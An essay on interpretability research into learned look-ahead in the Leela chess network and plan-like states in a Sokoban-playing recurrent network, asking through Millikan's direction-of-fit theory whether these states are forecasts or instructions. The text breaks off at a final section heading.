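# Look-ahead and plans inside chess and Sokoban networks: forecasts, instructions or both

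## The two game-playing networks and the question about their content

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program built around a neural network. The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, is a neural network that plays the box-pushing puzzle game Sokoban. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have studied these networks and found internal states that correspond to later moves. In the chess network, some states correspond to the best move two turns ahead. In the Sokoban network, some correspond to the direction a box will leave a particular square, sometimes dozens of steps before the push. Each network outputs only its next move and an estimate of how well the game will go.

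What kind of content, if any, do these states inside the networks have? Each corresponds to a move that nobody has made, in a position that may never arise, so it is not obvious what would make the state right or wrong. The states might resemble a forecast of rain, which is wrong if the day stays dry, or an order to close the window, which is not false if the window stays open. They might also resemble both or neither. Choosing between these options requires knowing a little about the games, more about the networks, and what philosophers mean when they call a representation correct.

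### The games

In chess, two players take turns moving, and a player wins by checkmate, an attack on the opposing king from which there is no escape. Here, a "move" is one player's turn, so from any position the player whose turn it is makes the first and third moves, and the opponent makes the second. The main line, or principal variation, is the best sequence of moves for both sides from a position.

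Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, illustrate their work with a puzzle in which White has a single winning move, knight to g6. (Letters name the columns of the board and numbers name the rows.) Black's only reply is to capture the knight with a pawn. White then gives checkmate by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The knight move is a sacrifice, a move that gives up a piece for a later gain, and its only merit is that it allows the checkmate on the third move. Someone who only counted the pieces after the second move would call it a blunder. The rook move wins only after the pawn has captured on g6.

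Sacrifices are useful for studying look-ahead, which means using information about later moves to choose the current one. A network that plays knight to g6 may have learned that certain kinds of knight move tend to be good, or it may be using information about the rook move that follows. Look-ahead along one line of play is simpler than search, in which a player generates several possible plans, evaluates them and picks the best.

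Sokoban is a one-player game in which an agent moves up, down, left or right on a small walled grid. When the agent walks into a box, the box slides one square in the same direction. The standard levels have four boxes and four target squares, and the agent solves a level by getting every box onto a target. The agent can push boxes but not pull them, so it cannot move a box out of a corner, because walls occupy the squares where it would have to stand. If that corner is not a target, the level can no longer be solved, though the agent can keep moving. Mistakes of this kind make the game hard. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory.

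The question of content is affected by whether the game has an opponent. Sokoban has no opponent and no element of chance, so whether a box will later move left from a given square depends only on the level and the agent's actions. In chess, every line of play includes moves that the other side chooses. White can plan to move a rook to h4, but in most positions White cannot force Black's replies.

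### The networks

The full Leela program combines a network with an external search procedure, which tries out many continuations and uses the network to suggest moves and judge positions. In that form it is among the strongest chess players. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer design that added over 100 points to the program's Elo rating and led to tournament victories over Stockfish, the perennial champion among chess programs. Jenner and colleagues removed the external search and studied an older Leela policy network on its own. This network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move.

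An online bot that used only a Leela policy network reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess, below the best humans but far above most amateurs. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tested the network from Jenner and colleagues' study on the same site, with some randomness in its opening moves. It reached ratings of roughly 2100 to 2300, depending on the time limit.

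Leela, the chess network, is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about the size of the smallest version of the language model GPT-2. A transformer processes a set of units, called tokens, which exchange information at every layer. Tokens are words or pieces of words in a language model, but in Leela they are the 64 squares of the board. Each square has a list of 768 numbers, which every layer updates. The squares exchange information through attention heads, 24 in each layer. Each head computes a weight for every pair of squares (64 × 64, or 4,096 weights) that determines how much information passes from one square to the other.

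At the end, the network turns the list on each square into two new lists: one, *a*, for the square as a starting point, and one, *b*, for the square as a destination. The score of a move from square *s* to square *t* is the dot product of the two:

score(*s*, *t*) = *a*(*s*) · *b*(*t*)

The network discards illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. So, apart from competition with other moves, the probability of "rook from d4 to h4" depends directly only on the final activity at d4 and h4. Because the network scores present moves from the squares they involve, Jenner and colleagues looked at the squares involved in future moves, where the network may also keep information about those moves.

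All of this happens in a single pass from input to output, and the network keeps no state afterwards. The original network also received the seven preceding positions, but Jenner and colleagues retrained it slightly so that it could do without them. When it is White's turn again after the capture on g6, the network computes everything afresh from the new position. Whatever state corresponded to the rook move during the first pass is gone before White can play that move.

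Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind designed the Sokoban network, the DRC, to test whether a network with no built-in planning machinery could learn to behave like a planner (*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, 2019). They judged planning by the agent's behaviour, specifically whether it coped with new levels, learned from little data, and did better with extra computing time. After a billion steps of training, their best version, DRC(3,3), failed on 1% of the test levels from the easiest set.

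The "3,3" stands for three recurrent layers that run three times for every step in the game. A recurrent layer keeps some of its activity from one run to the next. If *f* stands for one run through the three layers, *i* for the encoded picture of the board at the present step, and *s* for the activity left over from the previous step, then the new activity is

*s*′ = *f*( *f*( *f*(*s*, *i*), *i*), *i*)

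That makes nine layers of computation in sequence before each move. A small ordinary network then converts the result into probabilities for the four directions.

Each layer's activity consists of 32 channels, and each channel is a map with one number for every square of the board. A layer updates the number on a square mostly from the three-by-three block around it, and learned gates control how much of the old value stays. Every square also receives a summary of the whole board, because information from one corner would otherwise take several runs to reach the opposite one. Since the activity keeps the board's layout, a researcher can study what the network holds about a square by looking at that square's numbers.

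Different groups have trained their own copies of the DRC(3,3) design. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, gave theirs a symbolic description of an 8-by-8 board as input. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, gave theirs a 10-by-10-pixel image with a border of wall, in which each pixel is one square. Their network has 1.29 million parameters, less than an eightieth as many as Leela.

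In the DRC, activity carries over from step to step, so a state that corresponds to a push twenty steps away can still be present when the push is due. Leela's states do not carry over in this way. A plan in the everyday sense is made now and followed later, and only the Sokoban network could have a plan of that kind.

### Reading a network and changing it

Researchers have three main tools for finding out what a network's internal activity relates to. All three are easiest to understand in a simpler case than chess. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a network to count black shapes in an image, then tried to locate the count within the network.

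A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen fact from a network's internal activity. Probes are usually linear, which means they multiply the activity by a list of weights for each possible answer, add up the results, and pick the answer with the highest sum. Huang and Chang trained a probe to give the total number of shapes in an image from the activity at the location of one shape, in one layer. If the probe does well on images outside its training set, the activity contains information about the count. Careful researchers also train the same probe on something that should not contain the information, such as an untrained copy of the network, to check that the probe is not working out the answer itself.

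Activation patching tests whether a network's activity influences its output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as overwriting some of the network's activity during a run with activity saved from a run on a different input, and observing the effect on the output. Huang and Chang gave a network an image with two shapes and a second image with one of those shapes removed, and it answered 2 and 1. They then ran the network on the second image, but replaced the activity at the empty spot with the activity from the missing shape in the first image. When they did this in an early layer, the answer changed from 1 to 2.

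In chess, the second input is a position with a small change, such as an extra pawn. The researchers measure how far the patch lowers the log-odds of the best move. If *p* is the move's probability, its log-odds are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A drop of 1.5 lowers a move's probability from 50% to about 18%.

Ablation is a cruder method, in which researchers set part of a network's activity or connections to zero and see what the network can no longer do. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used it to find which channels of a Sokoban network carry information from one step to the next. They set a channel's stored value to zero and let the network recompute it from the current picture of the board alone. If the agent then solves fewer levels, the stored information mattered. They allowed the recomputation because holding a channel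 at zero throughout puts the network in a condition it never encountered in training, and it may then fail for reasons unrelated to the missing information.

A good probe yields a picture that anyone can understand, such as a Sokoban board covered in arrows, but it shows only that information is present, not whether the network uses it. In the last layers of Huang and Chang's network, probes on the shapes gave the correct count more than 90% of the time, but the network no longer used the count there, since patching those same locations no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, yet patching a shape that appeared in both images still flipped the answer.

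The same is true outside counting. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes earlier work on "amnesic probing", in which researchers delete the information that a probe has found and measure how the network then performs. A probe's performance was a poor guide to how much the network needed the information. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found the same in Sokoban. A probe for the next box that the agent would move scored 74 out of 100 on a measure that balances misses against false alarms. But when they edited the network's activity to change that probe's output, the agent's behaviour changed to match in only about 5% of cases.

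In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that changing a network's activity may disturb several things at once, or produce the expected behaviour by a route the network does not normally use. They would count a successful intervention as evidence that the activity influences behaviour, but not by itself as an explanation of the mechanism.

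If the evidence is good, a state in the network both corresponds to a later move and influences what the network does. This is roughly what researchers mean when they say that a network represents a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and say that a network "causally represents" one if a simple model can extract those actions from the network's present state and changing the state changes the actions accordingly. The first condition is what we would require of a forecast, and the second is what we would require of an instruction. Bush and colleagues also use both descriptions, referring to the same arrows as what the agent expects to do and what it plans to do. This is harmless for their purposes, but it leaves open whether the state is a forecast or an instruction.

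### Direction of fit

*Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) retells an example that the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave in 1957. A list of groceries may be a shopping list of what to buy or an inventory of what someone has bought. If the list includes butter and the bag contains none, the contents of the bag are wrong if it is a shopping list, but the list is wrong if it is an inventory. Philosophers call this difference the direction of fit. A descriptive representation is supposed to match the world, while the world is supposed to be made to match a directive one.

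The two lists may contain identical words, so reading a list won't show which kind it is. One has to know what the list is for. Training a probe is like reading the list. Ablation is more like tearing off a corner and watching what happens in the household. It can show that somebody relies on the list, but not which kind of list it is, because people rely on inventories too.

Ruth Millikan tries to explain what "for" means without assuming a mind that has purposes. She starts from the idea that anything with content must be able to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains why this condition is hard to meet. Suppose that a mental state represents whatever causes it, and that Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. Since a fox caused the state, the state must represent "a cat or a small fox", and Joan has made no mistake. Every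 error would then count as a correct representation of something else. A similar problem arises for the networks. If the state on h4 represents whatever move White goes on to play, it cannot be wrong, so it is doubtful that it represents anything.

Millikan's remedy is the notion of a proper function, which is roughly what things of a given type have done that explains why the type has continued to be reproduced. A thing can have a proper function and fail to perform it, even most of the time. The eyeblink reflex has the function of keeping foreign matter out of the eye, though it may fire uselessly many times for each time it does so. New things can have proper functions too. A chameleon's skin may take on a pattern that no chameleon has shown before, and the pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, because the mechanism that produces it works by matching the skin to the surroundings.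 This matters for game-playing networks, which constantly encounter new positions.

All of this can apply beyond the products of evolution. Millikan and others allow that functions can arise from learning, and on some accounts it is enough that a process keeps some things and drops others because of their effects. A trained network is therefore at least a candidate for having functions.

Millikan uses proper functions to define the two kinds of representation by their relation to their consumer, the mechanism that uses them. A representation is directive when it has the proper function of guiding its consumer to bring about a certain condition, called its satisfaction condition. She compares a directive representation to a blueprint, which shows what is to be done. A representation can be directive even if nobody fulfils it, and Millikan remarks that most of our desires may never come true.

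Descriptive representations are defined differently, by a condition that must hold in the world if the consumer (whatever uses the representation), guided by it in the normal way, is to do its job by design and not by luck. This condition is the representation's truth condition. Millikan's example is a belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. The belief helps to steer a person who wants to keep dry, and for it to help in the way that beliefs are supposed to, there has to be an umbrella in the closet.

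Applied to the puzzle, the definitions raise two questions about the state that corresponds to the rook's move to h4. The first is whether some later part of the network relies on the rook's going there, or on that being the best move, to do its own job properly. The second is whether the state's job is to get the rook to h4. Suppose a human opponent resigns after the knight move, as a sensible opponent would, so the rook never moves. The state was then false if it was a forecast of what White would play, but unfulfilled rather than false if it was an instruction.

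There are four possible answers. The states may be forecasts, which describe how the game will or should go and can be true or false. They may be instructions, which set out moves to be made and can be satisfied but cannot be true or false. They may be what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, single states that both describe and direct. Or they may have no content about the future, and be steps in working out the present move that happen to correlate with later moves.

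## What was found inside the chess network

Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela keeps information about a future move on that move's squares, and their knight puzzle can test this. If they are right, the activity on h4, where the rook will give checkmate, should affect whether Leela plays the knight to g6, even though the knight never touches h4.

### Choosing the puzzles and altering the boards

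Players can handle many chess positions without looking ahead, so Jenner and colleagues needed positions where rules of thumb fail. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning move and a main line, and used only those with lines of at least three moves. To remove the easy puzzles, they used a much smaller Leela network with 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if the small network gave each move the solver has to find a probability of at most 10%, while the full-size network gave each at least 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was more or less forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

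This selection favours sacrifices. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because it captures the piece that just moved there. The selection also guarantees that the best third move is the one Leela would choose on that turn. Experiments on these puzzles therefore cannot distinguish a state that corresponds to the best move from one that corresponds to the move Leela will make.

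The altered boards for activation patching also had to be chosen carefully, because if the two boards differ in some obvious way, patching will pick up that difference. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred small changes for each position by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving some other piece to an empty square. They kept the changes that pushed Leela's probability for the previously best move below 10% but lowered the small network's log odds for it by no more than 0.2. Of these, they used the one that changed the small network's output least. A change that greatly affects a strong network's output but barely affects a weak one's probably matters for a reason that lies some moves ahead.

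In the knight puzzle, the altered square is h6, which lies between h4 and the black king. Any piece there blocks the rook's check, so the sacrifice gives up a knight for nothing.

### The square where the rook gives checkmate

Jenner and colleagues patched every square in every layer, one at a time. In the knight puzzle, the most important square was h6 in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late layers. The two boards differ at h6, and the network reads g6 directly when it scores the knight move, so only h4 is surprising.

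The average over all the puzzles followed the same pattern. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square (the square where the piece lands) lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues excluded the altered square and the target squares of the first and third moves, then found the largest effect among the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle. These effects averaged 0.55.

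A move that starts at a probability of 50% has odds of 1. A drop of 1.88 in its log odds reduces those odds to *e*^(−1.88), or about 0.15, which is a probability of 0.15/1.15, or 13%. A drop of 0.55 reduces the probability from 50% to 37%. A move that starts at 90% would fall to about 58% after the larger drop.

The squares that pieces start from had little effect, and Jenner and colleagues do not know why. The opponent's squares also had little direct effect. All the reported effects were weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the opponent's reply does not land on the first move's target square. Jenner and colleagues suggest that some parts of the network may specialise in sacrifices.

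Sandmann and colleagues have since repeated the experiments, building on the published code. They used the original network, with its record of earlier positions, instead of the retrained copy that Jenner and colleagues had used. Selecting puzzles in the same way left them with 23,601 solved puzzles, of which 12,080 were suitable for patching. The third move's square stood out again, so the retraining does not explain the result.

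Researchers also applied Leela's output step to the activity of each earlier layer, as if the network ended there, and had the resulting players compete. The players read from layers 5 and 11 had ratings of 993 and 1,117, compared with 2,268 for the full network. In one puzzle whose solution also involves a knight sacrifice and a checkmate on the third move, captures ranked highest in the early layers, checks by layer 9, and a quiet rook move at layer 12. The sacrifice ranked highest only at the end. The moves read from the network therefore improve very little during the layers in which the third move's square gains importance, and a great deal afterwards. This is expected if the network works on the later move first and only then passes the result to the squares of the present move, though other kinds of late computation could produce the same late improvement.

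### Attention heads that connect the two moves

Any information the network stores on h4 can affect the knight move only after an attention head carries it to one of the knight's own squares, so Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of Leela's 360 heads in turn. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than the rest.

In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of L12H12's 4,096 weights is the one that governs how much information passes from the third move's target square to the first move's (from h4 to g6 in the knight puzzle). When Jenner and colleagues set this weight to zero, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

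Leela computes about 1.5 million such weights for each position, so the size of one weight's effect is striking. But the effect is large in only a minority of puzzles. The pattern reverses when the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, the other 4,095 weights together matter more than the single one.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found two more heads in the same network, L12H17 and L13H3, that also seem to carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. L12H12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate, and L12H17 in lines that do not. Sandmann and colleagues saw the same transfer of information in both additional heads. They also found that L13H3 partly makes up for the loss of L12H12 in puzzles where the right move ranks first in the network's intermediate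 layers but not in its output. Tests that remove one connection may therefore underestimate how much Leela depends on this transfer.

If Leela uses the rook's arrival on h4, some part of the network should also compute the effects of having a rook there. Jenner and colleagues looked for this computation in "piece-movement heads", whose weights match the moves of one type of piece. A rook head, for example, connects each square to the squares a rook could reach from it. By inspecting the weights, they identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly through the layers.

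They then blocked the information leaving the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece that makes the third move. In the knight puzzle, this would mean cutting the connections out of h4 in all the rook heads. They left one connection alone, the one back to d4, where the rook starts, so that the network could still take account of the rook's move but not of what the rook would do on arrival. For this test they used only puzzles whose main line continues past the third move, because otherwise there might be no consequences left to work out. (The knight puzzle, which ends with the third move, illustrates the method but would not have qualified.)

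In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect, so general damage to the network is unlikely to explain the drop. The effect depends on both the particular piece and a square it has not yet reached. However, the cut removes all the information that passes from that square through those heads, including information about the current board.

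### Reading the third move with a probe

Patching and ablation show that the third move's square matters, but not that the network's activity identifies the third move. For that, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe modelled on L12H12. It starts from the first move's target square, *t*, and gives every square *y* on the board a score for how likely it is to be the third move's target:

score(*y*) = (*U h*(*y*)) · (*V h*(*t*))

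Here *h*(*y*) is the list of 768 numbers on square *y* after a given layer, and *U* and *V* are tables of learned weights that reduce each list to 32 numbers. (The full formula adds a constant, which does not change the ranking.) In the knight puzzle, the probe compares the activity on g6 with the activity on each of the 64 squares and should give h4 the highest score. A second probe of the same form then finds the square the piece comes from.

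Jenner and colleagues trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. The probes' accuracy in predicting the third move's target square mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. Sandmann and colleagues got 90% in their replication.

The random network scores well above the 1 in 64 expected from blind guessing, presumably because even random weights pass on some information about where the pieces stand. Training accounts for the rest of the improvement over guessing. The 92% figure depends on the choice of puzzles, since Leela solves all of them and the opponent's reply is nearly forced. Where the opponent has several good replies, there may be no single third move to predict.

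### The same sacrifice in a newer network

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a method that, unlike a probe, does not require researchers to choose in advance what to look for. They studied BT4, a larger and newer Leela network. It finds the right move in 97% of puzzles with a checkmate in two turns and 71% of those with a checkmate in five, again without external search.

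Lin and colleagues' method approximates each layer of the network with two sets of 16,384 features, one for the attention heads and one for the rest of the layer. Only 30 features in each set are active on any one square. Researchers then work out what a feature stands for by looking at the boards and squares that activate it most. To explain a particular move, Lin and colleagues removed each active feature in turn, measured the change in the move's probability, and linked the most influential features into a map.

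One of the moves Lin and colleagues mapped is a knight sacrifice on g6 that prepares a rook's checkmate on h4. The map includes activity on g6 that reflects the pawn's protection of that square, and a group of features on h4 that they interpret as a rook attack. Other features, including one in the last layer, carry information from h4 back to g6. Jenner and colleagues had found the same route by a different method, in a network with different weights. In a second example, the opponent threatens checkmate on h7. One feature on h7 indicates that a knight can defend the square, and another carries this information to the square where the knight has to go.

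Lin and colleagues present these as case studies, and the meaning of each feature is their interpretation. They checked some labels against hand-written rules. For six features with tactical labels, the label fitted 64.5% to 98.3% of the cases where the feature was active. A label like "rook attack" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to a future attack or to the squares the rook already covers.

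### Longer lines and different kinds of puzzle

Jenner and colleagues state several limits to their findings. They chose positions where Leela was likely to look ahead, so they do not claim that it does so in every position. They do not describe the algorithm it uses to look ahead. They followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they have no evidence of search. They also did not separate the effects of moves beyond the third.

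Cruz studied the last of these, using the earlier puzzles for lines of five moves and about 2,200 new ones for lines of seven. Patching the fifth move's target square had a noticeable effect in most kinds of five-move puzzle. For the seventh move, the effect was small, and a probe did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is close to the limit of what Leela can use.

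How much a later move matters depends heavily on the kind of puzzle. Cruz sorted the puzzles by numbering their target squares in order of first appearance. The knight puzzle is type 112 because its first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4. In type 123, all three squares are different. Patching L12H12 lowered the log odds of the right move by 0.73 in type 112, the largest effect of any head in the three-move puzzles. No single head had a strong effect in types 122 and 123.

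In the longer lines, the effect of a later move's square depends on which moves share a target square. The effect is strong when the two preceding moves share one, as when the opponent captures a piece that has just moved. It is moderate when all three squares are different, and weak when the later move lands where the opponent has just moved, as in a recapture. So the fifth move's square has a strong effect in type 11223, where the third and fourth moves share a square, and almost none in type 11233, where the fifth move lands on the fourth move's square. L12H12 behaves similarly. In type 11223, it carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's.

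Cruz takes this to mean that the network has learned a general pattern that applies at several distances, not a separate rule for each turn. If so, activity on a square like h4 may indicate a follow-up to a capture but not how many turns away it is. The regularity is less secure than the basic results because Cruz derived it from the same puzzles it describes, it holds only loosely for the seventh move, and at least one type (12334) does not fit. Cruz also says the experiments cannot settle whether Leela is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

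### Two lines at once

To test whether Leela keeps track of more than one line, Cruz looked for positions where Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. After either move, Leela had to give at least 70% to one reply and then at least 70% to one third move. One of the two lines had to be the main line, which could not end in checkmate, and the first and third moves of both lines had to land on four different squares. The altered boards also had to work for both lines. Of 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles, 609 met these conditions. Cruz reports patching results for four types of puzzle, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 examples.

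Patching the target square of the first move in either the main line or the alternative consistently raised the odds of the other line's first move. That would happen in any network that scores moves by their squares. More interestingly, patching the target square of either line's third move often raised the odds of the other line's first move. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single line, and clearest in the puzzle types where L12H12 is most active.

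Cruz concludes that the network considers alternative sequences of moves. But move probabilities must add up to one, so when two moves share most of the total, weakening one tends to strengthen the other. The patching therefore shows that Leela contains information about the third move of each line, and that this information supports that line's first move. It does not show any step where the network compares the two lines, apart from the final conversion of scores into probabilities.

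The attention weights also suggest that the lines stay separate. L12H12 moved information from the third move's square to the first move's square within each line, but moved no significant amount between lines. Cruz found an exception in puzzles where two different first moves each lead to checkmate on the third move. The Lichess collection seemed to contain no suitable puzzles, so Cruz composed some by hand. In these, L12H12 also connected the third move of one line to the first move of the other. Such positions may be so rare that none appeared in Leela's training.

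Lin and colleagues found a similar separation in the newer network. For each position, they listed the 100 features that most influenced each of the two leading moves, then divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. This overlap averaged 7%, and was under 2% when one move was far ahead and about 8% when the two were close. The close cases matter most for the question of content, because in them a network can hold information about two continuations even though it can play at most one.

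## What was found inside the Sokoban agents

Researchers could follow Leela's line of play for only a few moves. The DRC keeps its activity from step to step, and half of the standard training levels take 30 moves or more, so researchers can watch a plan form and compare it with what the agent then does.

### What extra time does for the agent

Planning programs normally try out moves before making them, using a model of the game that computes the position each move leads to. Guez and colleagues gave their agent, the DRC, no such model, only a picture of the board and a reward, mainly for getting boxes onto targets and finishing the level.

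Researchers held the DRC agent still for up to ten steps at the start of each level, showing it the same picture at every step, to test whether it used the extra computing time. A network that only reacts to the picture gains nothing from this. The DRC's performance on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%, while a simpler recurrent network without the map-like layout did not improve. When the DRC was trained on levels with four boxes and tested on levels with seven, its performance fell by only 3.5%.

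Guez and colleagues defended their behavioural test by asking whether a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly should be ruled out as planning just because it worked differently inside. But behaviour alone doesn't show what changes in the network during the extra steps, so researchers had to examine its internals.

### An arrow for every square

Bush and colleagues guessed that a network that processes the board square by square would also plan square by square. They defined two properties of each square and trained probes to read them from the network's activity. "Agent approach direction" is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. "Box push direction" is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never.

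If several boxes will cross a square, its value describes only the next push, then changes after that push to describe the following one. These values depend on what the agent does, so nobody can read them off the board. Bush and colleagues let the agent finish (or fail) each level and then labelled the earlier boards. The labels therefore record what the agent did, whether or not it was the best option.

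The agent never pushes a box off most squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. To allow for this, Bush and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the probe's "left" answers are correct) with recall (how many of the true "left" squares it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers calculated a score for each of the five values and averaged the results, so that "left" counts as much as "never". Their smallest probes read only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for a given square. For the box's direction, these probes scored about 0.87, 0.93 and 0.87 in the three layers, compared with 0.25 for the same kind of probe reading the square's raw contents. For the agent's direction, they scored 0.80, 0.86 and 0.85, compared with 0.23 for the raw contents.

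Giving the probe the surrounding three-by-three block doubled the raw-board score for boxes to 0.52, but raised the best score using the network's activity only slightly, from 0.93 to 0.95. The network seems to have already gathered the relevant information from around the board and stored it in its activity at the square itself.

A plan might instead be a list of actions in order, such as left, left, up, right. Bush and colleagues tested this by training much larger probes, which could read a whole layer, to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. So the information that probes can read is organized by square rather than by time step. A left arrow on a square corresponds to the next box leaving that square to the left, whether that happens in three steps or thirty.

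Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, and the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some arrows were missing or wrong, more often for the agent's movement than for the boxes. The routes also changed during the first few steps. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a corridor to the nearest target. Pushing it there would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Over the next runs through the network, the arrows shifted to a longer route that left the corridor open. In another level, two boxes had routes to the same target until one route switched to another. These hand-made levels were chosen to illustrate the behaviour clearly, so they don't show how common it is.

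In a broader test, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps in each of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra runs through its layers, which they call ticks. The probes' scores rose over those ticks, and Bush and colleagues take this as evidence that the plan improves. But the scores measure agreement with what the agent later does, so they would also rise if the arrows merely converged on one of several equally good routes.

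The evidence for real improvement is stronger in levels that an early mistake can make unsolvable. Bush and colleagues built levels with a target at the entrance to a corridor, a box next to that target, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no waiting steps when the corridor was two squares long and three when it was 14 squares long. While the agent waited, the arrows for its path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. Once they reached the entrance, the arrows at the first box changed so that the agent would push it out of the way.

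### Changing the arrows

Bush and colleagues edited the arrows to test whether they affect behaviour. A probe has a list of 32 weights for each value, and adding that list to the activity on a square pushes the probe's reading towards that value.

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. In one set of levels the agent had to walk to the boxes along one of the routes, and in the other it had to push a box along one of them. The edit added "never" to the squares of the short route at every step, and added an arrow to the start of the long route until the agent or box had passed. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using untrained probes with random weights.

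| Edit, with 200 levels of each type | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, and their success varied greatly between random probes. The evidence is weakest for boxes in the first layer, where the trained probes beat the random ones by about 25 points. It is very strong for both kinds of route in the third layer.

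Another experiment is closer to the puzzle with the rook on h4, because it tests whether changing information about a later step affects the present one. Bush and colleagues used 200 levels with a corridor that the agent always blocked unless it had time to wait. They added one arrow at the corridor's entrance, corresponding to the agent walking in, which it can do only after dealing with the first box. In the second layer, this edit often led the agent to push the box aside and solve the level. Editing the box's arrow instead did no better than a random edit in the second layer, but worked well in the third. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between parts of the plan at or just after the second layer, and then adjusts the boxes' routes.

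### Prediction without control

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) put their definition of a causally represented plan into a formula. Let *z*(*t*) be the network's activity now, *s*(*k*) the board at some later time *k*, *a*(*k*) the action the agent takes then, and *m* a simple model such as a probe. The network causally represents a plan if

*a*(*k*) ≈ *m*(*z*(*t*), *s*(*k*))

holds on average when the network runs undisturbed, and still holds after someone changes *z*(*t*). The formula includes the later board because the arrows belong to places. To predict an action from them, one has to know where the box will be by then. Suppose the arrow on a square points left, and the agent pushes the box left when it gets there. If a researcher changes the arrow to point up, the agent should push the box up from that square.

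Taufeeque and colleagues tested both conditions on the hardest standard levels instead of hand-made ones. Their probes read all three layers at once. The box probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

For the second condition, they edited the activity more carefully than Bush and colleagues had. If *h* is the activity on a square and *p* the probe's weights for a direction, the edited activity is

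*h*′ = *h* + *p* · max(0, α − *h* · *p*) / ‖*p*‖²

This is the smallest change that raises the probe's reading for that direction to a chosen level α, and it changes nothing if the reading is already that high. The researchers also set the readings for the other directions to zero, then checked whether the agent's action changed to match.

| Probe | F1 (out of 100) | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
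|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |

The agent probe predicts fairly well but has little control over behaviour, much like the probe for the next box.

For the "best case" column, Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions at each point and counted a success if any of them worked without causing a dead end. They did this because, when an edit to the box's direction failed, the new direction often led to an obvious dead end, such as a box pushed against a wall that it would later have to leave. This is reasonable, but it gives each edit three chances. Three independent attempts that each worked 49.3% of the time would succeed at least once in about 87% of cases, and three at 7.1% would do so in about 20%. The higher figures are therefore roughly what extra attempts would produce anyway, and they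 don't show that dead ends caused the failures.

The low figure for the agent probe seems to conflict with the success rates above 90% in Bush and colleagues' experiment. Part of the difference arises because Bush and colleagues changed several squares and repeated the edit at every step, while Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the square in question. The levels also differed. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) later concluded that information about the agent's direction affects behaviour only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and their tests did not separate those moments from the rest. In Bush and colleagues' levels, the agent was walking towards the boxes with nothing to push, so the agent's arrows were most likely to affect its behaviour.

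### Walking in circles to gain time

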